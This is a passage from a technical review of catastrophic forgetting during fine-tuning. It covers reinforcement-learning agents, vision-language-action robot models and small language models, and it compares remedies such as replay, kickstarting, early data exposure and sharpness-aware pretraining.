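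- In the *imperfect cloning gap*, the agent is a slightly flawed copy of an expert that handles both. Its small errors add up, so it rarely gets as far as the FAR states, and correcting its behavior in CLOSE states damages the rest.

The forgotten skill is part of the new task in both cases, so forgetting also lowers the agent's score on the new task.

### A two-state example

Both gaps can occur in a world with only two states, A and B. The agent starts in A and moves to B with probability θ. Once in B, it stays there with probability *f*, which also depends on θ, so learning in one state changes behavior in the other. Moving to B or staying there earns a reward of 1 per step, staying in A earns *r*₀, and falling back from B to A earns *r*₁. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%. The total value from A is then

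*v* = 10 × [θ + *r*₀(1 − θ)(1 − 0.9*f*) + 0.9θ*r*₁(1 − *f*)] / (1 − 0.9*f* + 0.9θ).

For the state coverage gap, *r*₀ = 0, *r*₁ = −1 and *f* = 2|θ − 0.5|. The agent is pretrained only in B and learns θ = 0, which keeps it in B but would never get it out of A.

| θ | Chance of staying in B | Value from A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.11 | 78% | 2.22 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.34 |
| 1 | 100% | 10 |

Fine-tuning from A raises θ because the agent has to reach B to get any reward. But raising θ also makes the agent worse at staying in B. At θ = 0.11 the two effects balance and training stops, although θ = 1 would give more than four times as much reward. Pretraining covered only B, where θ = 0 and θ = 1 work equally well because both keep the agent there. Pretraining that included A would have favored θ = 1, so in this example wider coverage of states would have prevented the problem.

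For the imperfect cloning gap, *r*₀ = 0.99 and *r*₁ = 0. The chance of staying in B falls slowly from 100% at θ = 0 to 95% at θ = 0.975, then climbs back to 100% at θ = 1. A perfect copy of the expert has θ = 1 and a value of 10. A copy with θ = 0.95 sometimes slips back to A, where waiting pays almost as well, and fine-tuning then lowers θ all the way to 0.08. The final value is 9.93, so the agent loses very little, and it would still stay in B 99.6% of the time. The example shows a small copying error sending training in the wrong direction more than it shows the destruction of a skill. (The appendix's running text swaps the two formulas for *f*, but its captions pair them in the way that gives the stated values.)

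In another small example, an agent walks right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. It observes *o* = −*c* on the way out and *o* = *c* on the way back, and its probability of moving right increases with *wo* + *b*, where *w* and *b* are trainable. Pretraining covers only the way back. The agent can learn to go left through *b*, which applies whatever it observes, or through *w*, which ties going left to observing *c*. When *c* is small, the agent relies mostly on *b*, so learning to go right on the way out makes it forget how to return. In the earlier kernel analysis, this corresponds to an overlap of 1 − *c*² between the two trips. Wołczyk and colleagues found more forgetting when *c* was small, and also when the apple was farther away, because the agent then took longer to reach the return trip.

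### NetHack, Montezuma's Revenge and a four-stage robot task

The same team tested larger agents with and without methods that counter forgetting. Three of these methods add a penalty to the training objective:

- *Elastic weight consolidation* penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for the pretrained behavior.
- *Behavioral cloning* penalizes disagreement with the pretrained agent on a stored set of old states.
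- *Kickstarting* penalizes the same disagreement on whatever states the agent is visiting now.

NetHack is a dungeon game that generates new levels for every run. The pretrained agent had learned to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based program, from 115 billion recorded steps. The agent rarely got past the first level, so deeper levels were FAR states and the problem was an imperfect cloning gap.

| Agent | Average NetHack score |
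|---|---|
| Pretrained, no fine-tuning | 5,218 |
| Trained from scratch | 776 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioral cloning | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Plain fine-tuning left the agent worse than one with no pretraining, while kickstarting doubled the pretrained agent's score. The runs with retention methods also omitted a small bonus for varied actions, which may have contributed to the difference. Even so, pretraining on a huge amount of data didn't protect the agent by itself.

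Montezuma's Revenge is a video game with many rooms and few rewards. Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained an agent on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then fine-tuned it on the whole game from the first room. With plain fine-tuning, the agent's success rate in Room 7 fell considerably. It began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching that room again, but never returned to the pretrained level. With behavioral cloning or elastic weight consolidation, the success rate stayed near that level throughout. Behavioral cloning also gave a better final score than plain fine-tuning. When the team repeated the experiment with other starting rooms, behavioral cloning prevented the initial drop in all but one.

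In the third test, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, in that order. The pretrained agent could already complete the last two stages 100% of the time. Plain fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch, but an agent fine-tuned with behavioral cloning on old states completed all four stages 80% of the time. Storing only 100 old examples was enough for good results, though performance initially dropped more than with the usual 10,000.

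Variations on the robot task give the best evidence that the delay in reaching old states caused the forgetting. Plain fine-tuning caused no forgetting when the two known stages came first. When they came last, pretraining helped less as more new stages preceded them. For the final stage, a measure of how much faster the pretrained agent learned than one trained from scratch fell from 0.18 with one new stage to zero with four, but it stayed above 0.9 with behavioral cloning.

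These robots had been trained directly on all the skills they lost. Feng and colleagues' linear theory predicts that a specialized feature survives if fine-tuning inputs never use it, but these skills disappeared while the agent wasn't visiting the states that required them. The network evidently used shared features for the old and new stages. Making the network larger had no clear effect on forgetting.

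### Which remedy fits which gap

Kickstarting suits the imperfect cloning gap because the pretrained agent already behaves sensibly in most states. Training the new agent to imitate it does little harm early on and continues to protect the learned behavior as the new agent reaches deeper levels. In the state coverage gap, the pretrained agent has never seen the CLOSE states, so its actions there are unreliable. Kickstarting still makes the new agent imitate those actions, and it failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and the robot task. Behavioral cloning on old states lets the agent learn freely in CLOSE states while it rehearses the FAR ones.

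Even in NetHack, kickstarting struggled to preserve the agent's ability to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle deep in the dungeon, because the agent didn't encounter the puzzle early in fine-tuning. Behavioral cloning kept training the agent on the puzzle because it used AutoAscend's recorded games, which include it.

A kickstarting-style penalty was also important in Video PreTraining, an agent that learned from online videos. According to *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), removing the penalty, which kept the agent close to the pretrained model, made training collapse after some initial progress. Both remedies require a pretrained agent worth imitating, since they also preserve its mistakes.

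Wołczyk and colleagues did not vary the breadth of pretraining while holding its amount fixed. They show that an agent can lose a well-learned skill before it has a chance to use the skill, whereas the model in Uemura and Suzuki's theory never had the missing skill.

### Vision-language-action models

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model pretrained on images and text, then train it on recorded robot demonstrations. This second step can already damage abilities learned in pretraining. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), training on robot data alone lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about pictures, from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of general picture questions didn't prevent the loss. Random guessing would score far higher than 0.04%, so the model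 had probably stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have recognized what was in the pictures.

Once such a model has learned to control robots, it can be much better than a small network at keeping old tasks while learning new ones. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two models of about 3 billion weights, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, with three policies of 15 to 26 million weights trained mostly from scratch. Each learned ten simulated tasks in turn from demonstrations in LIBERO, a standard robot benchmark. During each new task, half of the training examples were replayed from earlier tasks.

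Forgetting here means the drop in success rate on a task after the model has learned it, averaged over all later stages. The table gives this drop in percentage points, averaged over three of the four LIBERO task sets.

| Model | 10 stored steps per task (0.2%) | 100 steps (2%) | 1,000 steps (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | 58 | 12 | 0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 75 | 18 | 2 |
| Small diffusion policy | 78 | 52 | 10 |
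| Small transformer | 71 | 46 | 26 |
| Small vision transformer | 60 | 49 | 19 |

The advantage is clearest with 100 stored steps. It is smaller on the fourth task set, whose scenes and goals vary more. With 100 stored steps, GR00T lost 53 points there and the small transformer lost 38. But GR00T had started at 85% and the small transformer at 40%, so GR00T kept more of its original success. Without replay, the large models lost between 56 and 76 points on the two task sets tested.

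To examine pretraining more directly, Liu and colleagues trained three versions of Pi0 with the same architecture. One had pretraining on images, text and robot data, one had only images and text, and one started from random weights. With 1,000 stored steps, they measured the following averages over three task sets:

| Pretraining | Success on tasks | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Images, text and robot data | 86% | −3 |
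| Images and text | 90% | 2 |
| None | 66% | −4 |

A negative number means that old tasks improved. By this measure, the model without pretraining resisted forgetting as well as the others, but it had also learned less. Pretraining helped retention when buffers were smaller. With only ten stored steps per task, all three versions forgot a great deal, but the one with robot pretraining forgot the least and kept partial success on some tasks.

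This comparison holds the architecture fixed, but it doesn't separate the three meanings of coverage. Image-and-text pretraining increases both amount and breadth compared with no pretraining, and robot pretraining adds more of both along with specific exposure to robot control. Model size also matters. When Liu and colleagues trained versions of Pi0 from scratch, performance on old tasks fell by 11 points in the smallest and rose by 5 in the largest. The gap between the large pretrained models and the small policies therefore overstates what pretraining contributes. The fine-tuning methods also differed, since GR00T's image and language parts were frozen while nearly all of each small policy was updated.

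Some of the lost skills were easy to recover. After Pi0 had learned one further task, Liu and colleagues took its image-and-language part and retrained the model on the previous task. It regained its earlier peak performance in 6% to 11% of the original training time. The small transformer needed 33% on one task set and 136% to 187% on the others. This suggests that Pi0 had kept much of what it needed for the old task, as the grammar networks did in the early phase of forgetting. It doesn't show that the skills would be as easy to recover after many further tasks.

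Replay may be unnecessary under some conditions. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained a large vision-language-action model on a series of simulated tasks by reinforcement learning with LoRA. On LIBERO's spatial tasks, average forgetting was 0.3 points. Then they changed one component at a time:

| Version | Forgetting (points) | Final success on trained tasks |
|---|---|---|
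| Large model, reinforcement learning, LoRA | 0.3 | 81% |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 79 | 30% |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 41 | 7% |
| Small model with similar initial performance | 11 | 13% |

Large-scale pretraining was therefore not enough without a gentle update. Hu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning helps because the model learns from actions it already tends to take, so its behavior shifts gradually. Supervised training can force it toward actions it would almost never choose. The game-playing agents showed that reinforcement learning isn't sufficient either. The small model in this test differed from the large one in both pretraining and size, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

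### Does the resistance hold on real robots?

*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) questions the results from simulation. The benchmark tasks resemble each other, and developers often include the benchmarks in pretraining data, so the apparent resistance to forgetting may come from exposure to these specific tasks rather than from broad pretraining. Some experiments also set the scale for robot movements using data from tasks that the model hasn't yet learned.

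Zhu and colleagues trained π0.5, a successor to Pi0, on real-world tasks for one-armed and two-armed robots, such as hanging a cup and folding a T-shirt. They scored performance from 0 to 100, with partial credit for completed steps.

| Tasks | Replay | Final average score | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five one-armed tasks | No | 31.4 | −81.0 |
| Five one-armed tasks | Yes | 97.2 | +1.5 |
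| Five two-armed tasks | No | 38.3 | −68.6 |
| Five two-armed tasks | Yes | 97.2 | +1.9 |

A small buffer was enough here as well. With a 2% budget (at most ten demonstrations shared among all the old tasks), the average change on earlier tasks was +0.25 points, compared with about −9 with a single demonstration per old task. How often training used the buffer also mattered. Drawing 5% of training batches from it left a loss of 21 points, while drawing 50% prevented forgetting but made new tasks harder to learn.

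The resistance therefore holds on real robots when training includes replay. Zhu and colleagues conclude that forgetting is worse in the real world than in simulation, but the losses they measured without replay are close to the 56 to 76 points that Liu and colleagues measured for large models, also without replay. The scoring methods differ, so the comparison is rough. Zhu and colleagues tested only a pretrained model, so their results don't show whether pretraining causes the resistance on real robots. The success that Hu and colleagues had without replay was only in simulation.

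Even with replay, the way a robot's outputs are scaled can determine whether it keeps its skills. Models usually output movements as numbers from about −1 to 1, which software converts into physical units. If this range corresponds to −10 to 10 degrees, an output of 0.5 means 5 degrees. If developers recalculate the conversion for a new task and the range now corresponds to −20 to 20 degrees, the same output means 10 degrees, which changes the robot's old behavior even if its weights stay the same.

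Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, compared ways of setting this scale on the same robot tasks, with the same pretrained model and replay method. Recalculating it at each stage lowered scores on earlier tasks by an average of 22.7 points. Fixing it in advance from eight short calibration recordings left those scores almost unchanged and gave a final average of 95.3. The scale that had worked best for Zhu and colleagues, taken from the first task, gave 97.2 for one order of the one-armed tasks but 45.7 for another. In the second order, the robot forgot almost nothing but learned later tasks poorly, because the first task, pressing a button, involved too small a range of movement.

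These robot experiments mostly measure whether a model keeps tasks it learned after pretraining. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (Garg, Xing and colleagues, 2026) looks at behavior learned during pretraining itself. Before fine-tuning, π0.5 couldn't grasp objects on their robot, but when told to put an object in a container, it moved toward the right container in 5 of 20 trials. After training on 30 demonstrations of picking up cubes, it did so in none of 20. On a laundry task, however, movement toward the basket rose from 6 to 10 of 20 trials, so the model hadn't lost the behavior on every task.

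Garg and colleagues then recorded the original model's attempts at picking up and placing objects and added them to the fine-tuning data. Although none of the recorded grasps succeeded, the new model moved toward the right container in 90% of trials and completed the task in 55%. The benefit extended to skills absent from all the fine-tuning data. When told to push an object, the new model attempted a push in 82% of rated trials, compared with 38% for a model trained on human demonstrations of the same pick-and-place tasks instead of the recorded attempts. Both models started from the same pretrained weights, so the difference came from the fine-tuning data.

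## Language models pretrained on different mixtures

Researchers have also pretrained small language models from scratch to study the effects of exposure to specific data and of the amount of pretraining. No published experiment seems to have varied the breadth of a language model's pretraining while holding the amount fixed, and then measured what fine-tuning erodes. Some experiments show that retention can change a great deal even when the data stay the same.

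### Early exposure to a skill

Feng and colleagues used language models to test their linear theory's prediction that early exposure protects a skill. They first pretrained the models on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They then taught the models a skill by post-training on either MusicPile, a collection of texts about music, or FLAN, a set of instructions with answers. Last, they fine-tuned the models on a different collection and measured how much of the skill remained. They followed music with chemistry or instructions, and instructions with chemistry or music. Most of the models had 135 million weights and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. The larger models had about a billion weights and were pretrained on 20 billion tokens.

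The treatment added some of the skill's training data to pretraining as well. In the main controlled test, pretraining included 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the music data. Even the largest music collection, at 300 million tokens, was only about 3% of the pretraining data. Every model then trained on music until it stopped improving on unseen music text, and after that on chemistry at a fixed learning rate.

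Before the chemistry training, all the models predicted music text about equally well, so a developer who tested them just before release would have had no reason to prefer one. Afterward, models pretrained on more music text predicted it better, whether the music collection had 30, 150 or 300 million tokens.

The models with early exposure had also seen the music data more often in total, which alone might have helped them. Feng and colleagues therefore ran another test in which each model saw every music token exactly once, in either pretraining or post-training. Models with more of the music in pretraining did worse before the chemistry training, because less was left for the stage devoted to music, but they did better than the others afterward. A weak start could explain a smaller drop but not a better final result, so the timing must have mattered.

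It is less clear how much of the data to move into pretraining. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the extremes, but they also report that retention kept improving as the share in pretraining rose. That would make 100% the best choice for anyone who cares only about performance after fine-tuning. An intermediate split makes sense as a compromise for a model that has to perform well both before and after fine-tuning. The results are stronger evidence for some early exposure than for any particular share.

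Both tests used a single learning rate for the chemistry stage. To check whether the result depended on that rate, the team varied the post-training and fine-tuning settings and compared whole learning–forgetting frontiers. In the 135-million-weight models, early exposure improved the frontier in all four combinations. Models with early exposure also kept more of their ability to predict ordinary web text.

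Results for the larger models were more mixed. Early exposure again helped them keep the music skill, but it made no noticeable difference to how well they kept the instruction skill from FLAN at a given level of success on the new task. When the team replaced FLAN with Tülu 3, a newer post-training mix that includes chat, code and safety examples, and then fine-tuned on music, early exposure helped again. Loss on Tülu 3 is an average over all these kinds of text, so the improvement doesn't show whether refusals lasted longer.

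In one of the larger experiments, Feng and colleagues also compared the frontiers at different points during fine-tuning. The ranking of the training methods had emerged after 6% of the fine-tuning tokens and stayed the same to the end, so the advantage of early exposure doesn't seem to require a long fine-tuning run.

Early exposure also helped when the team used LoRA for post-training, though full training generally gave a better tradeoff. LoRA preserved old abilities in the image and robot studies, but those studies used it for the later update. Here the team used it to teach the skill that the later update would erode, so the results don't conflict.

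In all these comparisons, the data added to pretraining came from the same collection that later taught the skill, so the comparisons test the effect of early exposure to that kind of data. Adding music to web text also makes pretraining slightly more varied, so the experiments don't rule out that any extra domain would have helped. To check this, the team could have added 300 million tokens of court rulings to pretraining and then taught the model music.

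### Familiar examples in OLMo 2

Feng and colleagues looked for the same effect in a released model, OLMo-2-7B, whose pretraining they couldn't change. They fine-tuned the version its developers had trained on Tülu 3 on 52 million tokens of chemistry text, then measured how its loss changed on 50,000 Tülu 3 examples. To estimate how familiar each example was, they used the loss of the base model, the version before post-training. A low loss means the base model already predicted the text well.

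The model forgot familiar examples less, and not simply because the post-trained model was better at them to begin with. Among examples on which the post-trained model had similar loss, it still forgot the familiar ones about four times less. The relationship also held within individual sources of the Tülu 3 data, so it doesn't come only from differences between, say, code and chat.

The result is consistent with the controlled experiments and extends them to a much larger model, but familiarity is only a rough measure of exposure to similar answers in pretraining. An answer might be predictable to the base model because the pretraining data contained similar answers, or because the model generalizes well from other kinds of text, which would be a benefit of breadth. Short, formulaic answers may also be easy to predict and hard to forget regardless of the pretraining data.

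Feng and colleagues gave each model at most one pass through the skill data during pretraining, so their results don't show what heavy repetition would do. They also tested only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning or training on people's preferences.

### What early data and replay do for the new task

Putting specialized data into pretraining can also help a model learn the specialty in the first place. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) measured this in models with 150 million weights. Each model trained on 4 billion tokens, of which 4 million were specialized data covering mathematics, code or instruction following.

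They express each improvement as a gain in *data efficiency*. If a method doubles data efficiency, ordinary training would need twice as much target data to reach the same loss. They first kept all the target data for the end of training and mixed fresh web text into that final stage. People normally use this kind of replay to protect old abilities, but here it improved performance on the new task. Data efficiency rose by a factor of up to 1.87 with a separate fine-tuning stage, and up to 2.06 when a single learning-rate schedule covered all of training.

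Next, they searched for the best schedule when some of the target data could also go in the earlier stage. In one of the three domains, early data added nothing to the 1.53-fold gain from replay. In the other two, it raised the gain from 1.85 to 2.49 and from 2.06 to 4.80. Early data also made replay less useful. In the coding experiment, replay no longer helped, and sometimes hurt, once 75% of the target data was in the earlier stage.

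The learning-rate schedule mattered more than replay or early data. Replacing the separate fine-tuning stage with a single schedule improved data efficiency by a factor of 2.8 to 9.9 without either. Researchers who change both the schedule and the placement of data could easily mistake a benefit of the schedule for a benefit of the placement.

Kotha and Liang also tested replay on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Mixing in general instruction data improved the model's success at navigating websites by up to 4.5%, and mixing in general text while it learned Basque raised its accuracy on Basque questions by 2%. They didn't have Meta's original data, so they used public collections they expected to be similar.

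These experiments measure how well a model learns the target task, but none includes a later training stage that could weaken what it learned. A model might learn a task more efficiently and still lose it just as fast. Feng and colleagues partly address this by adding replay during post-training and then fine-tuning on something else. Replaying web text as 1% of post-training helped their smaller models keep the skill, on top of the benefit of early exposure. It did little for the skill in the larger models but helped preserve their performance on web text.

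Feng and colleagues consider this consistent with Kotha and Liang's finding that early data makes replay less important. But in the larger models, replay did little to preserve the skill even without early exposure, so early data can't fully explain why replay helped so little. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, was more useful than replay at that size. It improved retention of the skill with or without early exposure, though it often made the models worse at predicting web text.

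### Replaying 1% of the old data

Replay during the final fine-tuning stage can work with very little pretraining data. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with between 41 million and 1.27 billion weights on a large web collection. They fine-tuned the models on 12 domains, including emails, legal texts and code, and mixed in 0% to 5% pretraining data. They stopped each run when the model was best at predicting unseen text from the new domain. Mixing in 1% was generally enough to prevent most of the forgetting, and it had little effect on how well the models learned the new domain.

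The team fitted a formula to the results for each domain:

loss on old data = loss before fine-tuning + *A* × *D*^β / ((1 + *Bp*)*N*)^α + *E*.

*D* is the number of distinct tokens in the new data, *N* is the number of weights and *p* is the share of replay. The other letters are constants fitted to each domain. *B* measures how effective replay is. It is about 9,100 for a collection of mathematics exercises, which differ greatly from ordinary web text, and 287 for English Wikipedia. The table shows the formula's predicted increase in loss on the old data after fine-tuning on 30 million tokens.

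| New data | Weights | No replay | 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exercises | 41 million | 1.82 | 0.12 |
| Mathematics exercises | 1.27 billion | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Wikipedia | 41 million | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Wikipedia | 1.27 billion | 0.07 | 0.06 |

About 0.05 or 0.06 of each entry is the constant *E*, which doesn't depend on replay. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Pretraining ended at a very low rate, and fine-tuning at a higher rate undoes some of the benefit, even on the same data. Apart from *E*, therefore, replay removes nearly all of the damage in the mathematics case.

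In one run, 1% replay used only about 600,000 tokens of old text. In a separate test, Bethune and colleagues limited the supply of distinct old tokens to between 32,000 and 3.2 million. When a long run repeated a very small supply many times, the model overfitted those passages and forgot more of everything else. They see this as evidence that diversity in the replayed data matters. But they changed the number of distinct tokens rather than the number of domains, so in this report's terms they varied amount.

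The 1% result concerns general ability to predict web text. It may not carry over to refusals, because a small random sample of web pages will contain few examples of a model declining a dangerous request. Protecting refusals would probably require replaying the safety data from post-training, which developers often don't publish.

We can't tell from the table whether more pretraining reduces forgetting. The models that had seen more data forgot less, but they were also larger, because Bethune and colleagues pretrained every model on 100 tokens per weight.

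### When longer pretraining increases forgetting

Extending pretraining while keeping the model's size fixed gives a very different result. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after later training, even though the model keeps improving during pretraining. They call this *catastrophic overtraining*.

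They first trained public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a predecessor of OLMo 2, to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens then scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on a set of general science questions, than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Overall, it performed about as well as a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion. When they trained the checkpoints to answer questions about pictures, those with more pretraining did better on the new task, but their scores fell more on several older tests.

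The team did not find overtraining in models with 7 billion weights, which they tested up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with roughly 3,000 in the billion-weight model, so the larger models may not have reached the point where the decline begins.

The OLMo checkpoints came from a single training run, so they also differed in learning rate. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, each through a complete learning-rate schedule. The models had 15 to 90 million weights and trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens of C4. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions on web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

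Despite this growing sensitivity, longer pretraining at first raises performance after fine-tuning, because the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows. Performance starts to fall when the extra damage from fine-tuning exceeds that improvement. Fine-tuning longer-trained models with a lower learning rate can delay that point, but it may also limit how much they learn. Even with the best learning rate for each new task, longer pretraining eventually worsened performance on web text after fine-tuning on four of six datasets.

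Springer and colleagues explain the pattern with the two-layer linear network that Feng and colleagues later borrowed, which learns its strongest features first. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the pretraining error by σ², but it also gives random changes to the weights another way to cause errors. If the noise has size γ and the network has *d* inputs and *d* outputs, learning the feature changes the error after noise by at least

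σ(2*d*γ² − σ).

With *d* = 100 and γ = 0.05, the term 2*d*γ² is 0.5. For a feature of strength 2, the expression is −3, so learning it can still be worthwhile. For a feature of strength 0.3, it is +0.06, so learning it makes the network worse after noise. The benefit of learning a feature grows with the square of its strength, while the harm grows only in proportion to it. Because the network learns the weakest features last, training for long enough will add some that do more harm than good.

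The team proves a similar result for fine-tuning when the new task requires much stronger features than pretraining did. Penalizing movement away from the pretrained network delays the decline but makes the network worse at the new task.

These experiments are hard to reconcile with the elasticity theory. If more pretraining data acted like a stiffer spring, the same update should have damaged pretrained abilities less, but it damaged them more. A general rise in sensitivity could instead explain why later TinyLlama checkpoints lost added behaviors faster, even if nothing pulled them back toward pretraining.

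All the extra tokens in the controlled runs came from C4, so the runs varied the amount of pretraining data rather than its breadth. They also measured the loss of general abilities, not of a behavior added in post-training.

### Changing retention without changing the data

The harm from longer pretraining depends on the training method as well as the data. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, pretrained models on the same data with different methods and found large differences in what the models later forgot.

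Pretraining can be pictured as a descent into a valley, where height is the loss and position is the setting of the weights. At the bottom, the ground is nearly level, so the damage from a small move depends mostly on how steeply the walls rise. For a fine-tuning update Δ,

forgetting ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ,

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance the weights move and κ is the *curvature* of the pretraining loss in that direction. If two models move equally far and one has a fifth of the curvature, it should forget about a fifth as much.

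*Sharpness-aware minimization*, or SAM, is meant to find a wide valley in the loss. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss fastest and measures the gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them using that gradient. This penalizes weights where a small change raises the loss a lot, but it roughly doubles the computation per step.

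Watts and colleagues compared SAM with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, in models with 20 to 150 million weights. They pretrained the models on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned them on code, mathematics, instructions or music. In one comparison, they pretrained 60-million-weight models on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on code until both reached the same loss on it. The AdamW model's loss on web text rose by about 0.5, while the SAM model's rose by about 0.1.

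SAM's advantage in the code experiments widened as pretraining grew from 12 to 192 billion tokens. The advantage remained when the team compared models with the same pretraining loss, so slower learning alone doesn't explain it. On three of the five fine-tuning datasets, AdamW models became more fragile once their pretraining loss fell to around 3.43. SAM models continued to retain more as they trained longer.

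Developers usually reduce the learning rate toward the end of pretraining. In the 60-million-weight models, spreading this reduction over the last 20% of pretraining gave the best model before fine-tuning, but limiting it to the last 5% gave the best learning–forgetting frontier. A higher peak learning rate also improved the frontier, even when it made the pretrained model worse.

To test SAM on a larger model, the team took OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, and continued its pretraining for 50 billion tokens, using the standard method for one copy and SAM for another. Before fine-tuning, the average benchmark score was 43.2 for the standard copy and 42.9 for the SAM copy.

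| Later training | Reduction in forgetting with SAM |
|---|---|
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Tülu 3 (instructions) | 35% |

The team gives conflicting accounts of a fourth dataset, MusicPile. They describe SAM as more robust on all four datasets when they present the results, but write in their conclusion that it did not reduce forgetting after training on music.

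The evidence only partly supports the proposed mechanism. SAM and higher learning rates did reduce curvature in the direction that fine-tuning moved the weights, but the formula usually overestimated forgetting, particularly after long pretraining with AdamW. It is therefore more useful as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

These results make it harder to draw conclusions from comparing released models. Two models trained on the same data could differ in how well their learned behaviors survive fine-tuning if their developers reduced the learning rate over different periods. Few comparisons can account for this. Developers usually choose the learning rate schedule for the quality of the pretrained model rather than for how well it survives fine-tuning.

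### The order of training data

How well a model resists unwanted changes can also depend on the order in which it learned different tasks. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on two conflicting copying tasks. Each problem shows four short strings with their answers, then a fifth string without one. In some problems every answer is the string's first symbol, and in others it is the last, so the network has to infer the rule from the four examples.

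With *balanced* pretraining, the two tasks appeared equally often throughout. With *imbalanced* pretraining, one task made up 90% of the examples at first, and its share gradually fell to 50%. Bruijns and colleagues then trained the networks to refuse one task and keep answering the other. Although 10% of the fine-tuning examples came from the task to be kept, the balanced networks began refusing it too, especially early in fine-tuning. The imbalanced networks rarely refused the task to be kept.

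The team traced this difference to the networks' internal organization. In a transformer, *attention* is the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The team replaced the second attention layer's output with its average value, which removed whatever that layer contributed to a particular answer.

| Pretraining | Accuracy on copying the first symbol | Accuracy on copying the last symbol |
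|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Imbalanced, starting mostly with the last symbol | 2.1% | 99.1% |

The balanced networks needed this layer for both tasks, while the imbalanced ones needed it for only one. Refusal training then built on the parts that already handled the refused task, so when both tasks depended on the same parts, the refusals spread to the other task. This is an example of the problem that shared features pose for narrow fine-tuning, and it arose even though both groups of networks had learned both tasks.

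The comparison has two weaknesses. First, only 22 of the 100 balanced networks learned to solve new problems, compared with all 100 imbalanced ones, and the team could test refusals only in the networks that had succeeded. Second, the schedules differed in more than order, because the imbalanced networks saw much more of one task. Its share fell steadily from 90% to 50%, an average of 70%. The results were equivalent when the other task came first, which at least rules out an explanation specific to copying the last symbol.

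Another experiment came closer to matching the totals. The networks learned to write short profiles of people, some of which broke rules such as "anyone named Bob is a builder." Rule-breaking profiles made up 40% of the data throughout for one group of networks, and rose steadily from 5% to 80% for the other. The team then fine-tuned all the networks on profiles that followed the rules. After that, both groups almost never broke a rule when writing freely. But when a prompt called for one of the rules, the group that had started at 5% gave less probability to answers that broke it than the other group did.

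Feng and colleagues, who seem to recommend mixing, and Bruijns and colleagues, who seem to warn against it, tested different things. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the skill made up at most about 3% of pretraining and then had a stage of its own, so its share of training changed greatly. Feng and colleagues measured damage from an unrelated update, while Bruijns and colleagues measured how far a deliberately trained refusal spread. Bruijns and colleagues also caution that their effects may not appear in larger models, which have to learn many tasks at once.

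### Breadth at a fixed amount

In the copying experiments, networks trained on the same tasks also formed different features, so a list of the domains in a model's pretraining data would not be enough to predict retention. Greater breadth might lead a model to build separate features for different domains or to share features among more of them, and the number of domains alone does not determine which.

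Researchers could use Feng and colleagues' setup to test breadth by replacing C4 with mixtures of 10 billion tokens each, drawn from different numbers of domains and all excluding music and chemistry. They would pretrain each model on a different mixture, teach every model music until they all performed equally well, then fine-tune them on chemistry at a range of learning rates and compare the frontiers between music and chemistry performance. If the broader models kept more of the music, neither extra pretraining data nor pretraining exposure to music or chemistry could explain the difference.

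Even then, the broader models might have kept more only because they needed smaller updates to learn chemistry. Measuring how far the weights moved and the curvature in that direction, as Watts and colleagues did, would help show whether that was the reason.

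## Forgetting benchmarks across released models

Researchers can't change the pretraining of a released model, but they can fine-tune many released models in similar ways and compare what each one forgets. ImageNet-RIB did this for image classifiers, and most of the benchmarks below do it for language models.

### How a forgetting benchmark works

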